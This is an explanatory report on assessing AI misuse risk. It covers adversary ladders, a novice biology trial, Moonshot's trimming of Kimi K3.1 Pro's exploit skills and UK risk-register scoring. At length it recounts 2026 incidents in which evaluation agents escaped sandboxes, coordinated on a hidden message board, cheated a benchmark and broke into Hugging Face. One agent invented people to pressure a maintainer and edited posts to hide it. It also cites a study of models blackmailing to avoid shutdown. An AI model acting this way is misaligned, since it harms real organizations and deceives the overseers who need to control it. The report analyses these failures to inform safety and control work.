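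Reassuring results are harder to get for the state program. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang recounts that in the same month Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. A trial with student volunteers could not have settled the question, because students don't have a state's laboratories, staff or time.

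### Distance to harm and marginal risk

In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, compares an adversary's position to a ladder below a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular adversary. The rungs are what the adversary needs to get there, such as expertise, money, materials, facilities and access. An adversary starts with some rungs in place, and a model may add others. The remaining gap is the distance to harm. The gate's height measures how hard the harm is to achieve, not how bad it would be.

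Suppose a harm requires ten capabilities and a model can supply three. A novice who starts with one still lacks six after using the model. A state that already has all ten gains only speed. A group that has seven, and lacks exactly the three that the model supplies, can now cause the harm. A release may therefore most affect adversaries of intermediate ability.

The ladder is less useful for measurement because nobody can count its rungs and one kind of resource can't replace another. For example, a model can write propaganda but can't supply an audience that trusts it.

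CSIS also recommends asking how much risk a model adds beyond the tools an adversary already has. Zhang calls this marginal risk, citing a 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues. Unlike a simple measure of uplift, it accounts for everything already available, including other AI models, so a new model that gives the same help as a free one adds little risk. Some developers include this comparison in their ratings. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, defines a "Limited" cyber risk rating partly by whether the model avoids materially expanding the threat relative to comparable open-weight models.

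This comparison can hide a gradual increase. If six releases in a row each raise a group's chance of success by one percentage point over the previous model, every developer can truthfully say its own release changed little, even though the group's chance has risen by six points. Developers would notice this only if they also compared each model with a fixed starting point, such as what the group could do before any of the six.

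### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Some of the best evidence on biological misuse by novices comes from a randomized laboratory trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet, and 77 chosen at random could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. The other 76 could not use AI. Both groups worked without instruction on tasks that model the work of producing a virus.

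Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core set of three tasks. The difference was not statistically significant.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed an effect. The result therefore does not show that the models made no difference. The researchers planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people succeeded without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI runs from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate.

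The participants' partial progress suggests a modest benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

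Models help novices much more with planning a procedure than with carrying it out. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virology procedure, compared with people who used only the internet. Carrying out a plan also takes manual skill, which is hard to learn from text. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

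The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of real misuse. The researchers provided a working laboratory and the materials, and they tested the steps separately, so even the few participants who completed the core tasks did not show that they could set up a laboratory or carry out the whole process alone.

The trial included no experts, who might benefit more than novices. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can ask precise questions and recognize wrong answers. CSIS describes research published in August 2026 in which specialists used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. The project needed specially adapted models and extensive laboratory work, so it provides little evidence about novices. It shows that AI can help well-equipped specialists make something new, but not how much AI would help a weapons program.

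The models are also more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and people have had more practice using AI. The trial is a good reason to rank a lone novice with a mid-2025 model lower than written tests would suggest, but not to lower the ranking of the state program.

### The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro

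The Beijing company Moonshot AI faced a similar decision about hacking in October 2026, when it announced its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the full weights by November 4. Before the release, the company noticed that the model became better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in later training. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

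Moonshot then measured the effect on its own test, in which a model has to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
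| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the hacking material | 90.5% |

With the hacking material, the new model would have gained about 57 percentage points over its predecessor. Removing the material reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3.

How much risk the release added depends on which model it is compared with. The increase over Kimi K3 is large. The cuts moved Kimi K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's model to below it, so there is no increase over that model on this test. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It compares its model with private ones, and says the model remains behind those that have been on the market for at least three months.

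For some adversaries, an openly released model is better compared with the best model they can already download than with private models. A criminal who has lost access to private models may gain a lot from a slightly weaker one that nobody can take away. DeepSeek's score therefore supports Moonshot's decision better than Moonshot's own principle does.

But that comparison changes quickly. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% in July on ExploitBench, another test of writing attacks, while the previous best open-weight model scored 24%. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that leading US models averaged 76.2%. K3.1 Pro would have been a huge advance for open models if Moonshot had released it then, but by October the same release could look like no advance at all.

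The cuts also limit some adversaries more than others. A novice who uses the model as downloaded gets the weaker version, but a state program could train the missing skills back in or use a better model of its own. Defenders lose something too, because finding flaws to fix takes much the same skill as finding flaws to attack. Moonshot argues that open models help organizations check old software that few people examine.

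### Ranking by capability when intent is unknown

Zhang's six attributes do not include intent. The profiles assume that an adversary wants to do harm and describe the means it would have. In effect, this sets intent to one for everyone, much as the Department of Homeland Security once set vulnerability to one.

This makes sense for an open release because an AI company has no intelligence service to tell it what foreign governments or extremist groups are planning, and those plans can change after the release. RAND made a similar argument about theft, but a company that guards its weights can still strengthen its defenses when a new enemy appears, which is no longer possible once the weights are published.

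The objection is that this approach overstates the risk of attacks that nobody is pursuing. Suppose a state program would succeed in half of its attacks but has only a 1% chance of trying one, while a criminal group would succeed in a tenth of its attacks and has a 90% chance of trying. The chance of a successful attack is then 0.5% for the state and 9% for the criminals, so the criminals are the greater risk if both would do the same damage. An analyst who ranks by capability would still put the state first, and a developer that follows this ranking might withhold a useful model because of an attack that will probably never happen.

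Zhang's budget figures give this objection some support. Most of the plotters had shown they wanted to kill people, but very few had much money. Aum Shinrikyo had both, so the combination is rare but possible. The record probably misses some secret state programs, though, because researchers can count only the plots that came to light.

A developer that doesn't know an adversary's intent can still estimate how likely the adversary would have to be to attempt an attack for the release to do more harm than good. Suppose a release brings benefits worth 5 units and raises a group's chance of success by 2 percentage points. If a successful attack would do 1,000 units of damage, the release does more harm than good only if the group is more than 25% likely to try. If an attack would do 100,000 units of damage, the threshold falls to 0.25%, and few analysts could be confident that the chance is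 lower.

An adversary's intent should count for a lot in ranking ordinary crime, where police records and past attacks provide evidence of it. Capability is the better guide for weapons that could kill very large numbers of people, because even a small chance of an attempt matters and nobody can recall the model once it has been released.

This reasoning can also be used to justify withholding almost any model, because anyone who imagines a large enough disaster can bring the threshold close to zero. CSIS's approach offers some protection, since it counts a capability as dangerous only if it weakens a real obstacle on a credible path to harm. Before ranking such a disaster above the fraud and ransomware attacks that criminals already commit, a developer should be able to name the obstacle and the kind of adversary it had been stopping.

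## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion, an attack with no human attacker

In July 2026 Hugging Face, whose website lets developers share AI models and datasets, discovered a break-in on its servers. The intruders were AI models taking a test, and they were looking for the answers. Nobody had told them to break in, and the company running the test did not yet know that they had. Amateurs, criminal gangs and state programs, by contrast, all consist of people who decide to attack someone.

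### From the first warnings to OpenAI's review

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an AI agent system had carried out the whole intrusion. Over a weekend, the agents took many thousands of actions and reached some internal datasets and several login credentials. Hugging Face did not know which model had powered them, but suspected either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without safeguards. The company responded as it would to any other attacker, by closing the weakness, rebuilding the affected machines, replacing credentials and reporting the intrusion to law enforcement.

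On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. It had been using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well they could exploit software flaws. To see their full ability, it had made them less likely to refuse and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The test environment was not supposed to give them open access to the internet, but the models found a way out, inferred that Hugging Face might store the benchmark's solutions, and broke in to get them.

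OpenAI published a fuller review, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on August 26. It called the models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and described problems that had begun in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports an alert on June 27.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission |
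| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to the agents' message board, but they let the evaluation continue |
| July 5 | After agents crash a shared internal service, OpenAI opens a security incident, and its repairs happen to erase the messages |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board |
| July 10–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| July 19–21 | OpenAI detects unusual activity, traces it to its models and announces its involvement |
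| July 30 | Anthropic discloses three incidents in its own tests |
| August | The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discloses another |
| August 26 | OpenAI and a team of independent investigators publish their reports |

OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone on its own task. The independent investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from advanced AI. They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 7 and 13, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

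Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Most agents had already found the right answer by cheating. They had also read that the benchmark checks how a model got its answer, so they kept looking for ways to make the cheating pass that check. OpenAI's own version of the test did not include the check, and the break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

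### Tests that spilled over at Anthropic, Meta and AISI

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 old test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, a model gained unauthorized access to real systems. The six runs affected three organizations, and the two that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

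Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that provided the test environment, the internet was in fact connected. Three different models were involved, and they behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and continued the attack.
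- Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then talked itself back into believing in the simulation. One of its grounds was that the computers gave the year as 2026.
- An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

In a similar case, Meta's model was supposed to attack a fictitious company but broke into a real one with a website of the same name. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Meta, too, blamed an error by Irregular.

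AISI, a British government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately connected its agents to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute was comparing a new simulated network with an existing one. It tested seven models on a hacking challenge, in 122 runs total, with the developers' filters switched off. On July 28 its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped the runs within about an hour.

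The institute then found 19 actions, across 10 runs, that went beyond the test and were directed at real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The nine Mythos 5 runs are not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

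### An adversary profile with two uncertain entries

The table applies NIST's three ratings for attackers to the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

| Rating | Evidence for a high rating | Evidence for a low rating |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Found flaws nobody knew about, worked in parallel for days, gained administrator access at two companies | Sometimes disrupted one another's work |
| Intent | Continued after noting that the attack was probably unauthorized | No sign of a wish to damage Hugging Face or profit from it; some agents refused to take part |
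| Targeting | Searched Hugging Face's systems for particular data | Chose the company only because it might hold test answers, and had broken into an unrelated application the day before |

Capability is the easiest entry to fill in, although the usual measures of it don't fit the agents well. RAND and Zhang both count an attacker's money and staff. The agents had neither, and OpenAI paid for the computing power they used.

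Intent is hard to judge because the word covers several things that usually go together in people. The agents pursued a goal, made plans and adjusted them when they failed, so in that sense the attack was deliberate. They showed no interest in hurting anyone, but a ransomware gang that attacks a hospital for money may have no interest in hurting patients either. A wish to do harm is therefore too strict a test for an adversary. A better test is whether the attacker knew an action was forbidden and did it anyway, and the agents differed on this.

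OpenAI describes one agent that wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorized harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this message as permission and carried on. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), the computer engineer Daniel Alabi argues that OpenAI went wrong by judging the model's intent only once, when the test began. He thinks developers should judge it again whenever a long task gives the model new abilities or tools.

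Investigators had one advantage over detectives who pursue human criminals, because they could read the agents' step-by-step reasoning in roughly 1,300 transcripts. This reasoning is useful evidence, but nobody knows how to guarantee that it matches what drives a model's behavior. AISI still cannot be certain when its agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

Targeting is hardest to rate in one of Anthropic's incidents. Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site, believing that only a fictional company would install it. A real security company's automatic scanner downloaded and ran the software, and the model used the collected credentials to get further into that company's systems. The model did not know the company existed when it published the software, so the company could hardly have identified this adversary by asking who had a reason to attack it.

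### A configuration failure

Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its models had been told something false about where they were, and most of what they did followed from that. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also emphasizes the testers' mistakes. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, he says that OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic and Meta had accidentally left a connection open, and AISI had deliberately opened one. He adds that nobody was monitoring the agents in any of these cases.

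Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told the same magazine that AI systems have long found shortcuts their designers did not intend. In these tests, people built agents to find security flaws, put them in weak or permissive environments and asked them to hack. She worries that talk of AI "going rogue" hides those human decisions.

This explanation accounts well for why nobody stopped the attack on Hugging Face sooner. OpenAI had software that checks models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. After later running the software on the records, OpenAI concluded that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI also found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software.

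Testers should check every connection before they begin, state which systems are off limits, watch the agents as they work and decide in advance who can stop a run. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause any activity that triggers its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The explanation doesn't account as well for why the models behaved as they did. An open connection makes an attack possible, but it doesn't explain why an agent would invent people to deceive a stranger. AISI did find that badly written prompts had made some of its tasks look impossible to complete without breaking the rules. But in other runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly and still went outside the task's limits. At OpenAI, the configuration was meant to prevent internet access, and the models got around it. Companies also have an interest in this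 explanation, because a wrong setting is easier to fix and admit than a flaw in the product.

### An insider threat

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) that AI models can be insider threats, as employees can. They start from the US government's definition, under which an insider uses authorized access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. This covers both an employee who leaks secrets on purpose and one who accidentally leaves secret documents on a train.

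That definition removes the problem with the adversary profile. If access and a harmful action are enough to make a model an insider, analysts don't have to decide whether it can have intent. Pistillo and colleagues note that AI models already work on classified US military networks. But most rules on insiders refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not apply to a model with the same access.

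Anthropic had made the comparison a year earlier, in its June 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*. Its researchers gave 16 models from several developers control of email accounts at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Anthropic reported that models from across the industry would resort to blackmail to avoid shutdown. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the results show that such behavior is possible but don't measure how often it would occur at a real company.

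In that study, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in about 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. Mythos 5 did the reverse in 2026, when it justified a real attack by concluding that it was in a test. A company therefore can't make models safe simply by persuading them that a situation is real, or that it is a test.

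Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, gave the insider comparison its widest audience. *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026) argues that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control, whether or not it is malicious. Companies already manage powerful employees by checking their identity, limiting their privileges and recording their activity. Nadella proposes doing the same with models and putting the controls outside the model, where it can't change them.

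Nadella's principles also include an emergency brake that always lets an authorized person stop a model mid-task. Models shouldn't check their own work, and an important result shouldn't depend on a single model. Companies should keep records that the model can't alter and tell affected people promptly when something goes wrong. Several of these measures address failures in the Hugging Face case, where agents looked for ways to alter the record of their actions.

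Pistillo and colleagues go too far, however, when they call the risk from a model "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from an employee. Governments decide whom to trust with secrets by examining a person's history, debts, foreign contacts and loyalties. A model has none of these. It also has no career to lose and no fear of prison, so the penalties that deter most employees don't affect it.

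A company can also run many copies of the same model. If one of its 100 programmers is dishonest, it can dismiss that person and keep the other 99. But if it runs 100 agents on one model and one of them sabotages a project, it has reason to distrust them all. An insider program is designed to catch the rare bad employee among many good ones, not 700 insiders who join the same attack within days.

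Requiring a second reviewer for sensitive work can fail as a safeguard when both reviewers are copies of one model. Suppose one agent writes code, another reviews it, and each overlooks a certain kind of flaw 10% of the time. The flaw gets past both 1% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 10% of the time if they are copies that always fail together. Nadella proposes using different models, which should help, but models from different developers may share a weakness. The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* mentions that every leading model AISI had tested for cheating did cheat.

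Copies of the same model can act differently. Some of OpenAI's agents read the message board, described the attack as unethical and left. Copying also helps defenders, because a company can test the same model in thousands of situations before giving it any access, which it can't do with a job applicant. When OpenAI withdrew its research model after the incident, it removed every copy at once. Fortune (2026) points out that the company could still identify the model and control its access, so the incident was not a complete loss of control.

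The insider comparison also fits only at OpenAI, which had given the agents computers and a task. They broke into Hugging Face as outsiders, so better supervision of Hugging Face's own staff and software agents would have made no difference. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, treats the model simply as the attacker. Its *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of security chiefs reviewed, calls the intrusion the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack. That description is enough for the victim, since the repairs are much the same whoever is attacking.

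### Misaligned models

OpenAI's August review examines the models' behavior in more depth than either of these explanations. It identifies four patterns: the agents cheated to get higher scores (known as reward hacking), kept going on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated when they were supposed to work alone, and took on goals from one another.

OpenAI traces some of this to training. During one of the model's training runs, the model tried to probe the surrounding computer systems more often, and training then reinforced this behavior. OpenAI had also trained agents to cooperate on shared tasks, and it believes they also cooperated on tasks where it had not allowed this as a result. Training may have unintentionally rewarded several of the habits that made the break-in likely.

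Several commentators think misalignment is the main lesson. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that a misaligned AI went rogue, and that playing the event down as anything less misses the point. One of the independent investigators, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and perhaps the last. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Scientific American that similar behavior at several developers suggests a stubborn problem. He said these companies still haven't solved it, even though they could earn billions by doing so.

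Whether "misaligned" fits depends on the incident. Some of OpenAI's agents were misaligned even in Google DeepMind's narrow sense, because they wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorized before they went ahead. Most of what Anthropic's models did was closer to a mistake, since they believed their targets were part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 is harder to classify because it recognized that the company was real, but in two of its four runs it reasoned that the company must still be part of the exercise.

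The remedy is therefore to change how developers train models. OpenAI is adding training tasks that reward a model for stopping or asking for help when a task is broken, and others that teach it to distrust instructions from unauthorized agents. It also paused some of its latest models' training, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

Whether such training will work is uncertain. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that developers must fix training but adds that nobody knows how. Anthropic took some hope from its newest model being the only one of three to stop by itself, but warned that three cases prove little. In September, however, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

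Misalignment also doesn't explain why OpenAI let the tests run. Its staff had seen agents using the message board in May and had traced an alert to the board in June. A company that blames only the model might retrain it without changing how the company responds to warnings.

The configuration and misalignment explanations are both right for the attack on Hugging Face. Working monitors would probably have stopped the agents in time, and better-trained agents would not have attempted the attack. Configuration was the larger cause of Anthropic's incidents, because a correct description of the environment might have prevented most of them. The model was the larger cause of the attempt to deceive a maintainer during AISI's test, even though the institute had made the attempt possible.

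### Assuming the worst of the model

Many security specialists would reply that they don't need to settle what a model intends. Nadella sets aside what he calls "the hard problem of alignment" and tells companies to assume from the start that a model is compromised. The argument is that a model can do damage only through the systems and people it can reach. If a company limits and records that access well enough to withstand a model that is trying to cause harm, those controls will also work on one that is confused, manipulated or careless.

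RAND and Zhang plan for human attackers in much the same way. For AI models, the approach has the added advantage that a company can start using it now, whereas nobody has a reliable way to train misaligned behavior away. AISI now applies the same principle in its tests, assuming that a capable model may go beyond its instructions and limiting in advance how far it could get.

The Hugging Face incident supports this argument up to a point. OpenAI's monitoring software only had to recognize dangerous actions, whatever the reason for them. During AISI's test, the person who rejected the malicious code did so without knowing that its author was an AI agent in a government laboratory.

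But containment depends on defenders finding the weaknesses before the model does. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment, but the agents got out through unknown flaws. When the company's repairs wiped out the message board, the agents had a new one within days, because the repairs closed one route without changing the behavior that led agents to look for another. Axios reports that the investigators from METR and Redwood Research think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

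An emergency brake also works only if someone uses it. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the evaluation on June 27, but they looked at the evidence and decided they didn't need to. They didn't understand why the agents were communicating, so the message board probably looked to them like a nuisance rather than the start of an attack.

Tight limits also make agents less useful. An agent that can read one folder and send nothing is fairly safe, but it can't do most of the work companies want agents to do. As companies give agents the access a human programmer or administrator would have, more of the possible harm comes from actions the agents have permission to take.

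Anthropic's more recent experiments show what such harm could look like. In simulations, AI agents secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, coached people to disclose confidential information and mislabeled transcripts to influence what happened later. An agent whose job is to write code or label transcripts can do some of this without breaking into anything, so a system that checks only whether each action is permitted would not detect it.

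A hospital might use an agent to write 10,000 discharge summaries a year, the notes that tell a patient's own doctor what treatment to continue. Suppose the agent leaves out a serious side effect in one summary out of every 1,000, because short and reassuring summaries earned better ratings in training. It has permission to read every record it opens and write every summary it files. If doctors check a random 5% of the summaries, they have about a 40% chance of seeing any of the ten bad ones, and they would probably take it for an ordinary mistake. They could check all 10,000, but then the hospital would save little by using the agent.

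## How the UK National Risk Register scores attacks, accidents and AI

A national government has to prepare for spies, storms and faulty software with one set of emergency services and a limited budget, so it needs a way to compare them. British officials put them all on one chart and released the latest version, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on July 14. It is the public edition of a classified assessment, and its main readers are emergency planners, businesses and charities. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), it covers 95 risks, of which 87 are standalone and eight are linked scenarios.

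### How a risk gets its place on the grid

Each risk on the grid has a score from 1 to 5 for likelihood and another for impact. Officials write and score a specific scenario for each risk, called the reasonable worst-case scenario. This is the worst plausible version of the risk once they have excluded highly unlikely extremes. The pandemic scenario is an unknown disease that makes up to half the population ill, with a 5–25% likelihood and a catastrophic impact. A milder pandemic would be more likely and do less damage, so it would be elsewhere on the grid.

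Because the register scores worst cases, it can give a cyberattack a low probability even when officials warn of attacks soon. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Cyber chief* of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The register gives a cyberattack on water infrastructure a 5–25% chance over two years, which officials label "highly unlikely". Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes the scenario behind that figure, in which attackers destroy a water company's ability to see and control its systems, and recovery takes months. The score covers only that scenario, so smaller attacks could be almost certain without changing it.

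Officials assess impact across seven kinds of harm, including deaths, economic damage and disruption to essential services. In the 2023 edition, they scored each kind from 0 to 5 and combined the scores, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*. They rate the water attack's impact as moderate, the middle level, which covers up to 200 deaths and costs of hundreds of millions of pounds.

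The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) sets out two rules for scoring likelihood. For accidents and natural hazards, departments use data, models and expert judgment to estimate the chance of the scenario happening within five years. For attacks, they weigh the adversary's intent against its capability and the vulnerability of its targets, then convert the result into a percentage chance over two years. The guide to the 2026 edition keeps both periods. It does not restate the three-part rule for attacks or announce a change to it.

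These are much the same factors as in the Homeland Security formula, except that British officials count vulnerability as part of likelihood. They also use the other rule for risks that nobody intends, such as a flood or a software fault, so those risks still get a place on the grid instead of falling to zero for lack of intent.

### Two years for an attack, five for an accident

The different periods make the two kinds of score harder to compare than they look. Suppose there is a 4% chance in any two years that the country's hospitals lose their patient records, and that this danger stays constant. The chance of getting through two years safely is 0.96. Five years is two and a half times as long, so the chance of getting through it safely is:

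0.96^2.5 = 0.903

The chance of at least one loss in five years is therefore about 9.7%. If the cause is an attack, officials use the 4% figure, which falls in the 1–5% band and scores 3. If the cause is a software fault, they use 9.7%, which falls in the 5–25% band and scores 4. The fault scores higher even though the patients are in equal danger on any given day.

The same calculation shows which attacks would score one point higher if officials judged them over five years.

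| Score | Likelihood band | Two-year chances that would move up a score over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 0.08–0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.4–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 2–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 11–25% |
| 5 | Over 25% | None, as this is the top score |

The 2026 register contains a real pair of this kind. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a cyberattack on data centers has a 5–25% likelihood. The grid in the UK government's guide puts accidental disruption to data infrastructure in the same 5–25% column, with an impact one level higher. The two risks are not equally likely just because they share a column, since the attack is scored over two years and the accident over five. At a constant rate, 5–25% over two years becomes 12–51% over five. If both risks have the same percentage, the attack is about two and a half times as likely in any given year.

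The official reason for the shorter period is that malicious threats can change much more quickly than other risks. That is a fair reason not to forecast attacks five years ahead, and it also means the constant rate in these examples is a simplification. If police break up the only group that would attack the hospitals, and do so after two years, the five-year chance stays at 4%. If better AI tools instead double the rate of attack for the remaining three years, the chance rises to about 15%.

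It is a weaker reason for putting both kinds of score on one scale. The 2025 edition describes the shared scale as allowing "like-for-like comparison", but it does so only roughly. Officials could fix most of the problem by scoring accidents over two years, as they do attacks, since the likelihood of a flood is no harder to estimate over two years than over five. Until they do, the grid makes attacks look less likely relative to accidents than they are.

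### AI as a cause of other risks

The guide mentions AI in two roles. One is making existing threats worse, since AI can automate cyberattacks, speed them up and let less skilled people carry them out. Officials added seven risks to the register in July, including cyberattacks on data and water infrastructure and on police systems. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) links these additions to the rapid spread and growing sophistication of AI.

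The rule for attacks can handle this fairly easily, because officials can raise the capability rating and leave intent alone, much as Murray and colleagues did when they estimated how AI would change ransomware. The grid is less suited to showing that several risks have worsened for the same reason. *Are we ready?* (2026), by the House of Lords National Resilience Committee, reports that the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, has said AI is "supercharging" dangers from cyberattacks to biological weapons. The committee complains that most British plans deal with only one emergency at a time.

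Suppose attacks on water companies and on data centers each have a 10% chance of happening in the next two years. If they are unrelated, the chance of both happening is 1%. If both depend on whether one hostile group gets hold of a powerful AI model, that chance could be close to 10%. The two risks would have the same positions on the grid in either case, but the country would need far more engineers on call if the attacks were linked.

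The UK government also treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. It doesn't plot chronic risks on the grid because they usually call for policy changes rather than an emergency response. It assesses them separately in its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025). Departments must also explain how AI and other chronic risks make each sudden emergency worse.

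Loss of control does not fit well as either a chronic risk or a cyberattack. An AI system that escaped its operators and shut down part of the power network would cause a sudden emergency, whereas chronic risks do their damage gradually. The shutdown would not be a cyberattack in the usual sense either, because no person would have ordered it. The Cabinet Office had noticed part of this problem by 2023, when it wrote that advances in AI had implications for both chronic and acute risks.

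The government prepares for consequences that many risks share. A hospital, for example, needs backup generators whether a storm or an AI agent has cut the power. This is a good argument against writing a separate plan for every imaginable AI failure, but the cause still matters for repairs. After a storm, engineers can reconnect the lines as soon as it is safe to work. If an AI agent might still be active in the network, they would first have to find it and cut off its access, or it could undo their work.

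### Trying to score loss of control

If officials treated loss of control as an attack, they could estimate capability from tests of AI models and vulnerability from the systems a model might reach. Intent would be harder to estimate. The agents that broke into Hugging Face pursued a goal for days but showed no sign of intending to harm anyone. Officials could treat every capable model as hostile, but this would give them an upper limit on the likelihood, not an estimate of it.

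The rule for accidents requires evidence of how often the event happens, but it doesn't require intent. No country has experienced a catastrophic loss of control, so the closest substitute for that evidence is expert opinion. The table uses ten-year estimates that US national security specialists gave Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, converted to the register's two periods by assuming a constant rate. The middle row is based on the median estimate, and the rows above and below it are based on the limits of the middle half of answers.

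| Ten-year estimate | Chance over two years | Score as an attack | Chance over five years | Score as an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3% | 3 | 8% | 4 |
| 33% | 8% | 4 | 18% | 4 |
| 75% | 24% | 4 | 50% | 5 |

The scores run from 3 to 5, which is a wide range, but the government accepted one just as wide for a mass failure of digital systems, which it judged 1% to more than 25% likely. The experts in the Australian stress test would also put loss of control high on the grid, in the same square as the pandemic. Their 10–20% estimate would score 4 for likelihood, and the catastrophic harm they expected would score 5 for impact.

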